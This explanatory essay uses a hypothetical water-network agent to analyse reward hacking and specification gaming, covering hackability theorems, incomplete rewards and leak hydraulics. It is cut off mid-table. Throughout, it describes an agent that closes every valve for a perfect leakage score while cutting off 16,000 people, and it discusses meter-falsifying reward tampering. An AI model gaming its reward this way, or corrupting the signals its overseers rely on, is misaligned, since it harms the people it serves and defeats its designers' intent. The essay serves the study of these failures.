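# An agent that closes water valves to eliminate leaks: why the reward favours it, and how side-effect penalties could prevent it

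## The valve case and the ideas needed to analyse it

Water companies lose some of their water through cracks and bad joints, and they lose more when the pressure in the pipes is higher. A company could use reinforcement learning to train a computer program to reduce these leaks by controlling the network's valves and repair crews. In this method, the program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Suppose the score depends only on how little water leaks. The program can then easily get a perfect score by closing the delivery valves, because pipes without pressure do not leak, but everyone downstream loses their water.

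The case is hypothetical, but published work comes fairly close to it. *A Multi-step and Resilient Predictive Q-learning Algorithm for IoT with Human Operators* (Grammatopoulou, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2020) applies reinforcement learning to records of 1,816 leaks in Arlington County, Virginia. Its algorithm plans a route for water across the county's 119 neighbourhoods, from the bank of the Potomac to the airport, that passes through as few leaking neighbourhoods as possible. For leaking neighbourhoods off the route, it recommends isolation from the network so that repairs can begin and costs fall. A human operator decides what to do with that recommendation, but the valve case has no operator.

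The valve case also leaves out a reward for meeting demand, which a careful designer would probably include. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, contains a simulated town water network in which the program runs the pumps. The reward rises with the share of demand met and falls with the risk of overflow, so a program that cut off the town would score badly.

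### Agents, policies and rewards

An *agent* is a system that observes a situation, chooses actions and receives a score for the results. Here the agent is the control program. The situation, or *state*, consists of the valve positions, the pressures and the condition of the pipes. The actions are moving a valve or sending out a crew. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "keep every valve half shut and never send a crew". A policy may also involve chance, such as a coin toss between two actions.

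The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, and a step here lasts one hour. Training aims at the total over time, the *return*, in which later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained their agents with γ = 0.99 in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. If a policy earns the same reward r every hour forever, its return is r/(1 − γ). Discounting therefore multiplies the return of every such policy by the same factor, so they can be ranked by hourly reward alone.

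Leike and colleagues also gave each of their environments two scoring rules. The agent receives one as its reward, while the other, the performance function, is hidden from the agent and captures what the designers want. They call it a specification problem when the two differ, as they do in the valve case. The score the agent receives is the *proxy reward*, and what the designer wants is the *true value*. Outside a test environment, nobody has written down the true value, which is a large part of the difficulty.

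### The example network

The network has three districts, each behind one valve. A valve can be open, throttled or closed, which gives its district a pressure head of 50, 25 or 0 metres. Pressure head is the height of the column of water that the pressure would support. Customers need 20 metres, so a throttled district still has running water. Leakage is proportional to pressure.

| District | People | Leakage when open (m³/h) | Leakage when throttled (m³/h) | Leakage when closed (m³/h) |
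|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 5,000 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| C (with a hospital) | 1,000 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 16,000 | 90 | 45 | 0 |

A repair removes 80% of a district's leakage. In district B, at full pressure, it would cut the loss from 40 m³/h to 8 m³/h. A repair takes four hours, and the crew can only work on a district that has been closed for it.

Write L for the cubic metres that leak in an hour and N for the number of people without water in that hour. Then:

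proxy reward = −L

true value = −L − N

One person without water for one hour thus counts as much as one cubic metre of leakage. A real utility would surely give the hospital extra weight, but the formula does not, so even this "true" value is crude. All the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) deliberately builds a gap between proxy and true reward into a toy cleaning task. Most recorded cases of such a gap were discovered by accident, after training or deployment. Invented cases are useful because the size of the gap is known, so one can measure exactly how much of it a remedy closes.

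### A side effect and a hack at once

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents with learning systems by where the design goes wrong. Two of its five problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective function. In its example of a negative side effect, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way, because the reward depends only on the box. In reward hacking, the objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might shut its eyes.

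The valve case fits both descriptions, and which one seems more natural depends on how one states the task. If the task is to reduce leakage, as written, the agent completes it, and the dry taps are a by-product, like the vase that breaks when the box is moved. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) traces such by-products to agents that act on models with parts of the environment missing. An agent could minimise leakage using a model that includes valves, pressures and cracks but no customers.

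The designer meant the agent to deliver water and lose less of it on the way. By closing the valves, the agent earns the score without doing that job, in a way the designer would immediately reject. The textbook section *Social Impact* describes a closely similar case, in which a delivery robot puts all the mail in the garbage so that no mail remains undelivered. In both cases, the count of failures reaches zero because the service has stopped.

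So the supply cut is a side effect of the stated task, but it is also a hack if we judge it against what the designers meant. I think both labels can apply, and the choice between them matters mainly because they suggest different kinds of repair.

Calling the behaviour a side effect points towards a general penalty on disturbing the world, which might carry over from one task to the next, while calling it hacking points towards fixing this particular reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks of a flawed reward from hacks of an environment with too few constraints, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. In the valve case, a designer could add a term for customers to the reward, or constrain the environment by fitting each valve with a mechanical stop.

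None of this implies a fault in the learning method. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title as a name for much the same phenomenon and attributes it to a misspecified task. A classroom exercise in *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows how to tell a bad objective from bad training. An agent moves about a grid with pits. With a reward of +5 for falling into a pit, the agent learned to seek pits although a better policy was available, so the training was at fault. Above a reward of 7.774, falling in becomes the best policy. At +20, all ten training runs learned that policy, which was the correct result for that reward. Closing the valves also indicates a bad objective, because it reduces leakage to zero and no other policy can do better under the reward.

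### Why closing a valve is not tampering

Suppose meters send leakage readings to the program that computes the reward. An agent with access to the meters could make them read zero while 90 m³/h still leaked. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering, which means that the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. The agent may alter the reward function itself or, as here, corrupt the information the function receives. The paper's definition excludes merely gaming a reward function.

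By that definition, closing a valve is not tampering, because the meters correctly show zero leakage. The distinction matters in practice because tamper-proof meters would stop the false reports but would not help the 16,000 people without water.

Papers differ, however, in how they use these terms. In the tomato-watering environment of Leike and colleagues, an agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. Leike and colleagues classed this as reward gaming, while *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) labels the same environment as observation or reward tampering. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hacks, treats tampering as one form of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, also count tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider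 the line between tampering and gaming somewhat imprecise, but it is clear enough in the valve case.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues supplied the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the true value. The two are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

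J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, a move from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true value. One such pair is enough. The network supplies several:

| Valve positions | Proxy reward per hour | True value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All open | −90 | −90 |
| All throttled | −45 | −45 |
| A and B throttled, C closed | −30 | −1,030 |
| All closed | 0 | −16,000 |

Throttling the open valves improves both the proxy and the true value by 45. Closing them completely improves the proxy by another 45 but lowers the true value by 15,955. Closing only the smallest district is enough to meet the definition.

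Leaving something out of a reward does not always have this result. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are harmless as long as everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. The leakage reward falls far short of this condition, since it includes at most 40 points an hour per district and omits between 1,000 and 10,000.

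Their main theorem is much less forgiving than the cleaning example. Across all policies, including those that involve chance, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The argument is easiest to follow for policies that may remember a coin toss made at the start:

1. Suppose two rewards never reverse each other's order, and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both.
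2. Let a weighted coin choose between these two at the start. As the chance of the best policy goes from 0 to 1, the value of the mixture climbs steadily under both rewards.
3. Any third policy ties with the mixture at some weight α under the proxy and at some weight β under the true value.
4. If α and β differ, a mixture with a weight between them beats the third policy under one reward and loses to it under the other. That is a reversal, which step 1 ruled out. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rankings are the same.

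A designer can avoid this result by allowing fewer policies. If the valves could only be open or throttled, nobody would lose water, so N would always be zero and the leakage reward would equal the true value. But crews could then never repair a pipe, because the district must be closed for repairs.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, and a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost every proxy fails this standard, so it cannot separate reasonable proxies from foolish ones. They start instead from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. In one of their simulations,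 the proxy was average traffic speed, and the optimised vehicles blocked the motorway on-ramps, which sped up the motorway but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Suppose the base policy is that of human operators who only move valves between open and throttled. Proxy and true value then agree in every recorded hour, with a correlation of 1, so the leakage reward looks flawless. The all-closed policy still has a far lower true value than the operators' policy, so this is hacking on the second definition as well. Repairs would break the agreement between proxy and true value. During a four-hour repair in district A, leakage drops by 10 or 20 m³/h while 10,000 people have no water, and the missing term would show only in those four hours of the operators' data.

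## Why closing the valves gives the lowest leakage

In the example network, halving the pressure halves the leakage. Leakage in real pipes doesn't follow this rule exactly, because the holes change size as the pressure changes. The amount they change determines how far a water company can cut leakage while still supplying people with water, but closing the valves gives the lowest leakage regardless.

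### How leakage depends on pressure

For a hole of fixed size, conservation of energy gives the orifice equation:

Q = C_d × A × √(2gh)

Q is the flow through the hole, A is the hole's area, h is the pressure head inside the pipe minus the head outside, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The discharge coefficient C_d corrects for losses at the opening. Q is proportional to the square root of h, so halving the pressure difference would cut leakage by only 29%.

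Engineers usually work with a more flexible formula, the power law:

Q = C × h^α

The constant C and the exponent α are fitted to measurements. The orifice equation is the case α = 0.5. The example network uses α = 1, which *Analytical scaling relations to evaluate leakage and intrusion in intermittent water supply* (Taylor, Slocum and Whittle, 2018) describes as standard practice.

Measured exponents vary widely. *Experimental Study Exploring the Interaction of Structural and Leakage Dynamics* (Fox, Collins and Boxall, 2016) cites values from 0.52 to 2.79 for districts in Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom, and from 0.40 to 2.30 for failed sections of pipe from real systems. Exponents for laboratory leaks can be much closer to the textbook value. *Pressure vs. Flow Relationship for Pipe Leaks* (Walski, Whitman and colleagues, 2009) reports a median of 0.54 across leaks of many shapes and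 sizes.

Most of the variation probably comes from holes that widen under pressure. According to van Zyl, Lambert and Collins (2017), in *Realistic Modeling of Leakage and Intrusion Flows through Leak Openings in Pipes*, the area of a hole changes in a straight line with the head, A = A₀ + mh, where A₀ is the area at zero head and m is the area that each metre of head adds. Putting this into the orifice equation gives

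Q = C_d × √(2g) × (A₀h^0.5 + mh^1.5)

The first term is the flow through the original hole, and the second is the flow through the part that the pressure has opened. A narrow crack gets most of its flow from the second term, so its exponent is nearer 1.5. In their example, a crack 100 mm long runs lengthwise along a PVC pipe, and each metre of head adds 4.75 mm² to it. At 15 metres the pressure has therefore added about 71 mm², which hardly matters to a wide crack but more than quadruples the area of a very narrow one:

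| Width of the crack at zero head (mm) | Area at zero head (mm²) | Exponent at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 |

A pipe's material affects both how it fails and how far it stretches. Asbestos-cement pipes tend to crack lengthwise, while steel and cast iron tend to corrode through. Fox and colleagues report that exponents above 1 came mainly from lengthwise cracks and clusters of corrosion holes. Polyethylene keeps stretching for hours under constant pressure, so its leakage depends on past as well as present pressure.

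Exponents above 1.5 need another explanation. One possibility van Zyl and colleagues consider is that a crack stays shut until the pressure reaches a threshold. If every leak in a network stayed shut below 20 metres, the company could supply everyone just below that pressure and lose no water to leaks. But real networks also have plain holes, which leak at any pressure.

For any positive α, h^α shrinks as h falls and reaches zero when h does. Leakage cannot be less than zero, so zero pressure gives the minimum. Van Zyl and colleagues warn against using a fitted power law outside the range of measured pressures, and zero will nearly always be outside that range. The warning doesn't affect this conclusion, because their equation also gives zero flow at zero head for a hole of any shape.

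### The policies compared

Taylor and colleagues study intermittent supply, in which a utility delivers water for only part of the day. They write the volume that leaks in a day as

V = t × k × A × H^α

where t is the hours of supply, A the combined area of all the holes, H the average pressure head and k a constant. A repair makes A smaller, throttling lowers H, and closing the valves sets t to zero. Since the formula is a product, one factor at zero is enough.

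The next table applies these options to the example network. It keeps leakage at 90 m³/h with the valves open and varies the exponent:

| Policy | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (the example) | α = 1.5 | α = 2.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Throttled | 64 | 45 | 32 | 13 |
| Repaired, open | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Repaired and throttled | 13 | 9 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

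Once the crew has finished, the best policy that keeps everyone supplied, repairing and throttling all three districts, earns a proxy reward of −9 an hour, while closing the valves earns 0. Closure would still earn more if a repair removed 99% of the leakage instead of 80%, because the network would still lose 0.45 m³/h. Only a network with no leaks could tie with closure. The 9 m³/h that closure saves is about half a litre an hour for each of the 16,000 people who lose their supply.

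Discounting widens the gap, because a valve closes within minutes and repairs take longer. With γ = 0.99, closing the valves in the first hour has a return of 0, while a network that was repaired and throttled from the first hour would have a return of −900. The example's single crew needs twelve hours to repair the three districts, and if it starts with B and finishes with A, the return drops to about −975. Real repairs can easily take weeks, since someone has to find the leak, schedule the work and dig up the road. If the throttled network waited three weeks for its repairs, the return would be about −4,477, close to the −4,500 for never repairing anything.

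A discount factor of 0.99 per hour is too low for this job even when the agent has the right objective. Repairing all three districts leaves people without water for 64,000 person-hours. Under the true value, the saving of 36 m³/h over throttling alone makes up for that in about 74 days, which is well worth it for pipes that last decades. But at γ = 0.99 the discounted saving can never exceed 3,600, so an agent maximising the true value would not send the crew. A designer could fix this with a γ much closer to 1. Under the leakage reward, closing the valves would still have the highest return, since every other policy has a negative return at any γ.

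### Pressure management

Engineers routinely lower water pressure to reduce leakage. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Protecting Water Quality Through Distribution System Pressure Management* (2021), defines pressure management as keeping pressure within an optimal range throughout the network. It gives the example of a utility serving 6,000 people that was losing about 30% of the water it produced. After the utility installed pressure monitors and a regulating device, the loss fell to 22%.

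GI Hub, an infrastructure organisation, describes self-learning software that already optimises pressure in Cape Town, and credits it with 38% less water lost through leaks and 58% fewer bursts. GI Hub does not explain how these figures were measured, and they may come from the vendor. But lower pressure does seem to prevent bursts more generally. WaterWorld's *Leakage Reductions* cites 112 datasets from 10 countries, and most of the datasets showed significantly fewer bursts after pressure management.

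*Water Saving and Energy Reduction through Pressure Management* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger saving from a field experiment in Beijing. The experiment lowered the pressure at a district's inlet from 38.8 to 33.2 metres, and the minimum night flow fell by 83%. Night flow is a common stand-in for leakage because most customers are asleep. But a drop that large would require an exponent of about 11 in the power law, and even the highest field exponent above would give a drop of only 35%. Something other than the leaks' response to pressure probably contributed, so this result is a poor guide to what other networks could save.

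In *Leak Management in Water Distribution Networks Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Javed, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted 641 publications on reinforcement learning in water distribution networks, only two of which dealt with leakage.

Human operators also lower pressure to reduce leakage, but they keep it above a minimum, which the leakage reward doesn't require. *Real-Time Control of Pressure for Leakage Reduction in Water Distribution Network* reports field experiments in Benevento, Italy, where the aim is the lowest pressure that still guarantees service at the critical node, the point in the network that is hardest to supply. EPA reports that most US states set a minimum of 20 pounds per square inch, or about 14 metres of head, so that firefighters have enough pressure. The Water Research Foundation (2013) recommends more than 35 pounds per square inch (about 25 metres) in normal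 conditions. A throttled district in the example is at about 25 metres.

Suppose the example's valves could maintain any pressure. Lowering the pressure from 50 metres to 20 would save 54 m³/h and leave every customer with water. Lowering it from 20 to 0 would save the remaining 36 m³/h but cut everyone off. The reward for each cubic metre saved is the same in both ranges, so an agent that has learned to manage pressure well down to 20 metres has no reason to stop there.

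Some utilities restrict supply even without such an agent. Taylor and colleagues suggest that intermittent supply at low pressure may be so common because it is an easy alternative to major pipe repairs. Even moderate reductions in pressure may cause harm that the example leaves out. *Associations between Perceptions of Drinking Water Service Delivery and Measured Drinking Water*, a study of rural Alabama, cites a British case study that found a very strong association between low pressure at the tap and diarrhoea. People reported both the pressure and the illness themselves, which makes the link less certain.

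### What happens when the pressure goes

When the pressure inside a pipe falls below that of the surrounding groundwater, h becomes negative and groundwater flows in through any cracks. In the equation of van Zyl and colleagues, this inflow is negative leakage. If the reward used this signed value, the agent would score above zero for drawing groundwater into the drinking supply.

The contamination reaches customers when the supply returns. Taylor and colleagues divide each delivery into a first flush, as water rushes into the empty pipes, and the steady flow afterwards. They cite measurements in which bacteria that indicate faecal contamination were 18 to 20 times more concentrated in the first flush. Some households can let this water drain away, but those with storage tanks often collect it.

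Valve movements can also damage the pipes. If a valve closes too quickly, the moving water sends a surge of very high and very low pressure through the network, which engineers call water hammer. EPA describes a utility serving 1.3 million people that installed monitors after three breaks on one main. Its valve operations were causing about 15 pressure swings a day, ranging from below zero to 323 pounds per square inch, or about 227 metres of head. The utility halved the peak pressure by changing how it operated the valves. An agent rewarded for reaching zero leakage as soon as possible would close valves quickly.

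Studies of intermittent water supply give some idea of how closed valves would harm people's health, although the people studied do get water some of the time. Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate that intermittent supply causes 17 million infections, 4 million cases of diarrhoea and 1,560 deaths a year worldwide. They also cite a study in the slums of Addis Ababa, *Piped water supply interruptions and acute diarrhea among under-five children*, in which the odds of acute diarrhoea were 4.8 times as high with intermittent supply. Yet 94% of the study's water samples carried a low risk of contamination. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the sampling may have missed the first flush of water after supply resumed.

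Research in Malawi points to reduced washing as another explanation for illness after water interruptions. Niven, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between Water Supply Interruptions and Water Use, Drinking Water Quality*, surveyed 237 households in a town on the edge of Blantyre. About a third had lost their water at least once in the previous four weeks. Among children under five in those households, diarrhoea was 1.85 times as common as in the other households, and respiratory infection with fever was 1.98 times as common. The affected households' drinking water was no more contaminated than their neighbours', but they were several times more likely to skip laundry and some handwashing.

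This was a single survey, so it cannot establish that the interruptions caused the illness, and the confidence intervals only just exclude no difference (1.02 to 3.37 for diarrhoea). If lack of washing is the reason, an agent that closes the valves for good could still make people ill. It would never send anyone a contaminated first flush, but people could not wash their hands, and the hospital in district C would have no water.

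### Whether later leaks would deter the agent

Pipes that repeatedly empty and refill tend to break and leak, so this consequence of cutting the supply does count in the leakage reward. *The hidden costs of resorting to intermittent supplies* (Charalambous, 2011) compares a network before and after a period of rationing. Breaks on the mains rose from one per 7.14 km to one per 2.38 km, and breaks on customers' connections rose from 15.5 to 29.7 per thousand. Leakage grew by an amount equal to about 9% of the water entering the network.

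Water entering the network fell by 17.5% in the first year of rationing and 9.1% in the second. Once full supply returned, intake was 12.8% higher than before rationing began, although customers were using slightly less. At that rate, if nobody mended the new leaks, the extra intake would cancel both years' savings in just over two years. Charalambous worked for the water board of Lemesos in Cyprus and clearly opposes rationing, but the breaks and the extra intake both support that position.

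The Nicosia water utility, elsewhere on the island, expects a similar pattern. According to Politis' *Water Cuts Every Other Day In Shortage*, it used its records of cuts in 2008 and 2009 to estimate the effects of supplying water on alternate days for a year. It expects about 30% more faults, a 5% rise in unbilled water and three years of recovery. The total cost would be roughly €9 million, with about €6.2 million of that falling in the three years after the cuts ended. The cuts may never happen. Cyprus Mail's *water development dept denies it plans to shut off water supply* (2026) reports that the government's water development department denied having decided on any.

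So a designer might hope that the leakage reward would discourage closure by itself, because the agent would eventually pay for the damage. Whether it does depends on how long the scoring lasts and whether the valves ever reopen. Suppose, pessimistically, that one week of closure leaves the example network leaking 50% more for the rest of the year, at 67.5 m³/h when throttled instead of 45:

| Policy | Leakage in the first week (m³) | Leakage in the first year (m³) | Return at γ = 0.99 |
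|---|---|---|---|
| Throttled throughout | 7,560 | 394,200 | −4,500 |
| Closed for a week, then throttled | 0 | 579,960 | −1,247 |
| Closed for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The damage appears only after the first week, so it doesn't affect the score of an agent evaluated on that week alone. If the score covers the whole year without discounting, throttling the valves scores better than closing them for a week, because the temporary closure leaks 47% more over the year. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the temporary closure scores better, because most of the extra leakage comes too late to affect the score much.

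Permanently closing the valves ranks first, or ties for first, under all three ways of scoring. The new breaks appear when the pipes refill, which never happens under this policy. If a designer lengthened the scoring period and made the damage from refilling arbitrarily severe, an agent that had already closed the valves would only have a stronger reason to keep them closed.

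## Why the harm to customers is missing from the reward

An agent that closes every valve in the example network gets the highest possible score while 16,000 people go without water, because the reward has no term for harm to customers. Careful people leave similar gaps in contracts, so the designer was not necessarily careless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with a contract under which one person works for another. A *complete contingent contract* would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. It would align the worker's interests exactly with the employer's, but writing one is practically impossible or too expensive. Economists and legal scholars have long studied why, and many of the reasons they give also apply to reward functions.

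### How a designer comes to leave out a cost

Leakage is easier to measure than hardship. A flow meter on the pipe into a district gives a reading every hour, but a low reading looks much the same whether the residents are asleep or their taps are dry. Rewards can leave out what is hard to measure, just as contracts often omit terms that a court couldn't verify at reasonable cost. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is straightforward to measure and well-being extremely difficult, so they reward only revenue and engagement quality. A water company could at least count the people behind each closed valve, but this would be a rough measure of hardship because it would give a person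 away on holiday the same weight as a patient on dialysis.

The company also doesn't bear most of the harm. It pays for treating and pumping the water that leaks away, but its customers live with the dry taps. Economists call this an external cost, or *externality*. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define an externality of an AI system as an effect on other people that they haven't agreed to and aren't compensated for. They distinguish *direct alignment*, in which the system's goals fit those of its operator, from *social alignment*, in which they fit society's goals and take into account the welfare of everyone affected.

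In two of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer called Mark builds a model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. In one version Mark is dismayed, so the system has failed by its operator's own standards. In the other he finds out and carries on, which makes it a failure of social alignment. The valve case could be either kind of failure. A company horrified by the dry taps would correct the reward as soon as it heard about them, but one that cared only about its water losses would have no reason to, and its customers can't switch to another network. Korinek and Balwit expect that social alignment will generally require outside intervention, for example through laws or social norms.

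Someone may even notice that the reward omits harm to customers and keep quiet about it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this in contracts, where one side may avoid mentioning a gap because doing so would reveal information that makes the contract less valuable. A software vendor paid by the volume of water saved would have a similar motive.

Often, though, the designer will have assumed that the water stays on. Suppose the company paid a human contractor for every cubic metre of leakage removed. Even if the contract didn't mention customers, the contractor would know not to shut off the town's water. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that law and culture supply *implied terms*, which fill the gaps in human contracts, and they want researchers to build AI systems that can do the same. The valve agent can't fill the gap this way, because it has only its reward and its experience. The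 designer wouldn't notice the omission from the company's records either, because supply never varied under operators who only opened and throttled the valves.

A designer who remembered the customers would still forget something else. People use mains water for drinking, washing, heating, putting out fires and many other things, and stopping the supply disrupts each use differently. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) sees very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly once a system leaves the laboratory or an artificial setting such as a Go board. A water supply has no set of rules that defines success in the way the rules of Go define winning.

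Leaving the list unfinished can be sensible. People sometimes sign an incomplete contract because they expect to know more later and can then renegotiate. A designer might likewise start with leakage alone and add terms as problems come up. This works only if the problems develop slowly enough to correct, whereas a valve closes within minutes.

### Why the missing variable goes to its limit

Leaving supply out of the reward does harm only if the agent then changes supply. Russell (2014) explained in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

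The arithmetic is simple in the example network, where the leakage in m³/h is

leakage = 0.4h_A + 0.8h_B + 0.6h_C

and h_A, h_B and h_C are the pressure heads in the three districts. Nothing in the formula gets worse as the pressure falls, so the best value for each head is zero. The number of people with water doesn't appear in the formula, but it depends on the heads and drops to zero with them.

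Russell wrote "often" because a variable that doesn't affect the objective can end up at any value. For example, once the valves are closed, leakage is zero whether the repair crew works all night or stays at home, so the agent gets the same reward either way.

Russell was contributing to a discussion on Edge.org that opened with Lanier's (2014) essay *The Myth Of AI*. Unlike Russell, Lanier argued that the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world, and that the algorithm behind it matters little. He imagined cheap drones that kill people, and thought it would make no difference whether terrorists, teenagers or a program sent them out.

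A mechanical stop that kept every valve at least half open would protect customers from vandals and faulty software as well as from an agent with a bad reward. But it would also prevent the closures that repairs require, so it would need an override. If the agent could use the override, customers' protection would again depend on whether the reward included harm to them.

### A model of incomplete rewards

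Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result much like Russell's observation. In their model, a state of the world consists of n attributes, s₁ to sₙ, all of which people care about. (Their own symbol for this number is L, which would clash with leakage.) They assume the following:

- The true value U rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Lowering one attribute therefore makes room to raise another.
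- Each attribute has a floor, written bᵢ for attribute i.
- The reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than n, and it rises with each of them.
- The agent changes the world gradually, and its reward eventually gets as close as possible to the maximum, or grows without limit if there is no maximum.

All three functions are continuous. For the recommendation system, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let U be the sum of the four attributes and require the sum of their squares to be at most 100. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and its reward is revenue plus engagement quality:

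| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the middle row the change is an improvement, because the system had too little revenue and engagement to begin with. After that the true value falls, and it ends below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the reward and found that each eventually led to a loss. In the water network, likewise, throttling the valves raises the true value, but closing them lowers it by far more.

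Their first theorem is about an agent that settles into one final state. In that state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This would increase the reward, so the agent could not yet have reached the maximum.

A floor may be tolerable, so this theorem alone doesn't prove that the outcome is bad. The second theorem gives the condition under which a low enough floor on a missing attribute guarantees that optimising the reward will eventually push the true value below a chosen level u, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds for every incomplete reward exactly when, for every u, the possible states with a true value of at least u form a *compact* set, which includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction.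 Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable.

The proof that compactness leads to the loss has four steps:

1. Among the possible states with a true value of at least u, find the one with the highest reward. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. Starting from that state, lower a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. The floor must be low enough to leave room for this.
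3. The new state has a higher reward than any state with a true value of at least u.
4. An agent whose reward approaches the maximum must eventually pass the reward found in step 1. From then on, its true value is below u.

Conversely, when the set isn't compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a reward and a route on which the agent maximises that reward while the true value keeps returning to u or higher.

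The condition tends to hold when each extra unit of any attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before. This seems realistic for water, since a household values its first bucket of the day far more than its fiftieth.

### Testing the model on the valves

The valve case can be modelled with two attributes, the leakage avoided and the number of people with water, with only the first rewarded. People want more of both, as the model requires. Water pressure would fit the model less well, because customers want enough of it but not so much that the pipes burst.

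The assumption about resources fits less well. In the model, giving up a little of one attribute makes room for a little more of another. Here, the agent can lower the head to 20 metres without giving up anyone's supply, but just below that a whole district loses its water at once.

The first theorem's conclusion still holds in the example. Every district with water leaks, so the agent can stop the leakage only by cutting everyone off. But if the only leaks were cracks that stay shut at 20 metres of pressure, closing the valves would not increase the agent's reward. Maximising the reward reduces the missing attribute only if the two conflict, as they do in the example because the pressure needed to supply customers also causes leaks.

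The second theorem requires an attribute that can fall very far, but the water supply can fall only until all 16,000 people have lost their water. The recommendation example has a similar limit. Because the constraint uses squares, a negative attribute takes up as many resources as a positive one of the same size, so the missing attributes end at zero and the true value ends at 14.1. That constraint doesn't rise with every attribute when attributes can be negative, so the example illustrates the first theorem better than the second.

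An outcome can be worse than doing nothing even if its harm is finite. Closing all the valves saves 90 m³/h compared with leaving them open, so under the example's true value it does net harm if more than 90 people lose their water. It is worse than throttling if more than 45 do. The total harm grows for as long as the valves stay closed, reaching about 140 million person-hours after a year.

Finally, the model assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest reward. That is easy with three valves, since the agent only has to try closing each one and see its score improve.

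### Adding supply to the reward

The designer can add the missing term to the reward, and engineers do. The town water network in *Gym4ReaL* already has a reward for the share of demand met. The same collection includes a reservoir dam whose reward has five terms. Three encourage the agent to meet daily demand, prevent overflow and avoid running short. The other two penalise releases that are physically impossible and releases that exceed the day's demand.

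Agents can learn from rewards like these. In 13 year-long test runs, the trained agent avoided overflows at the dam much better than simple fixed rules did. In 20 test runs on the town network, another trained agent also outperformed the fixed rules, including the network's default controls.

Neither reward has a term for leakage, so a designer who wanted both would have to combine them. Suppose the designer gives the two equal weight:

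combined reward = share of demand met − share of the original leakage remaining

If everyone uses the same amount of water, the example network gives these scores:

| Valve positions | Share of demand met | Share of leakage remaining | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
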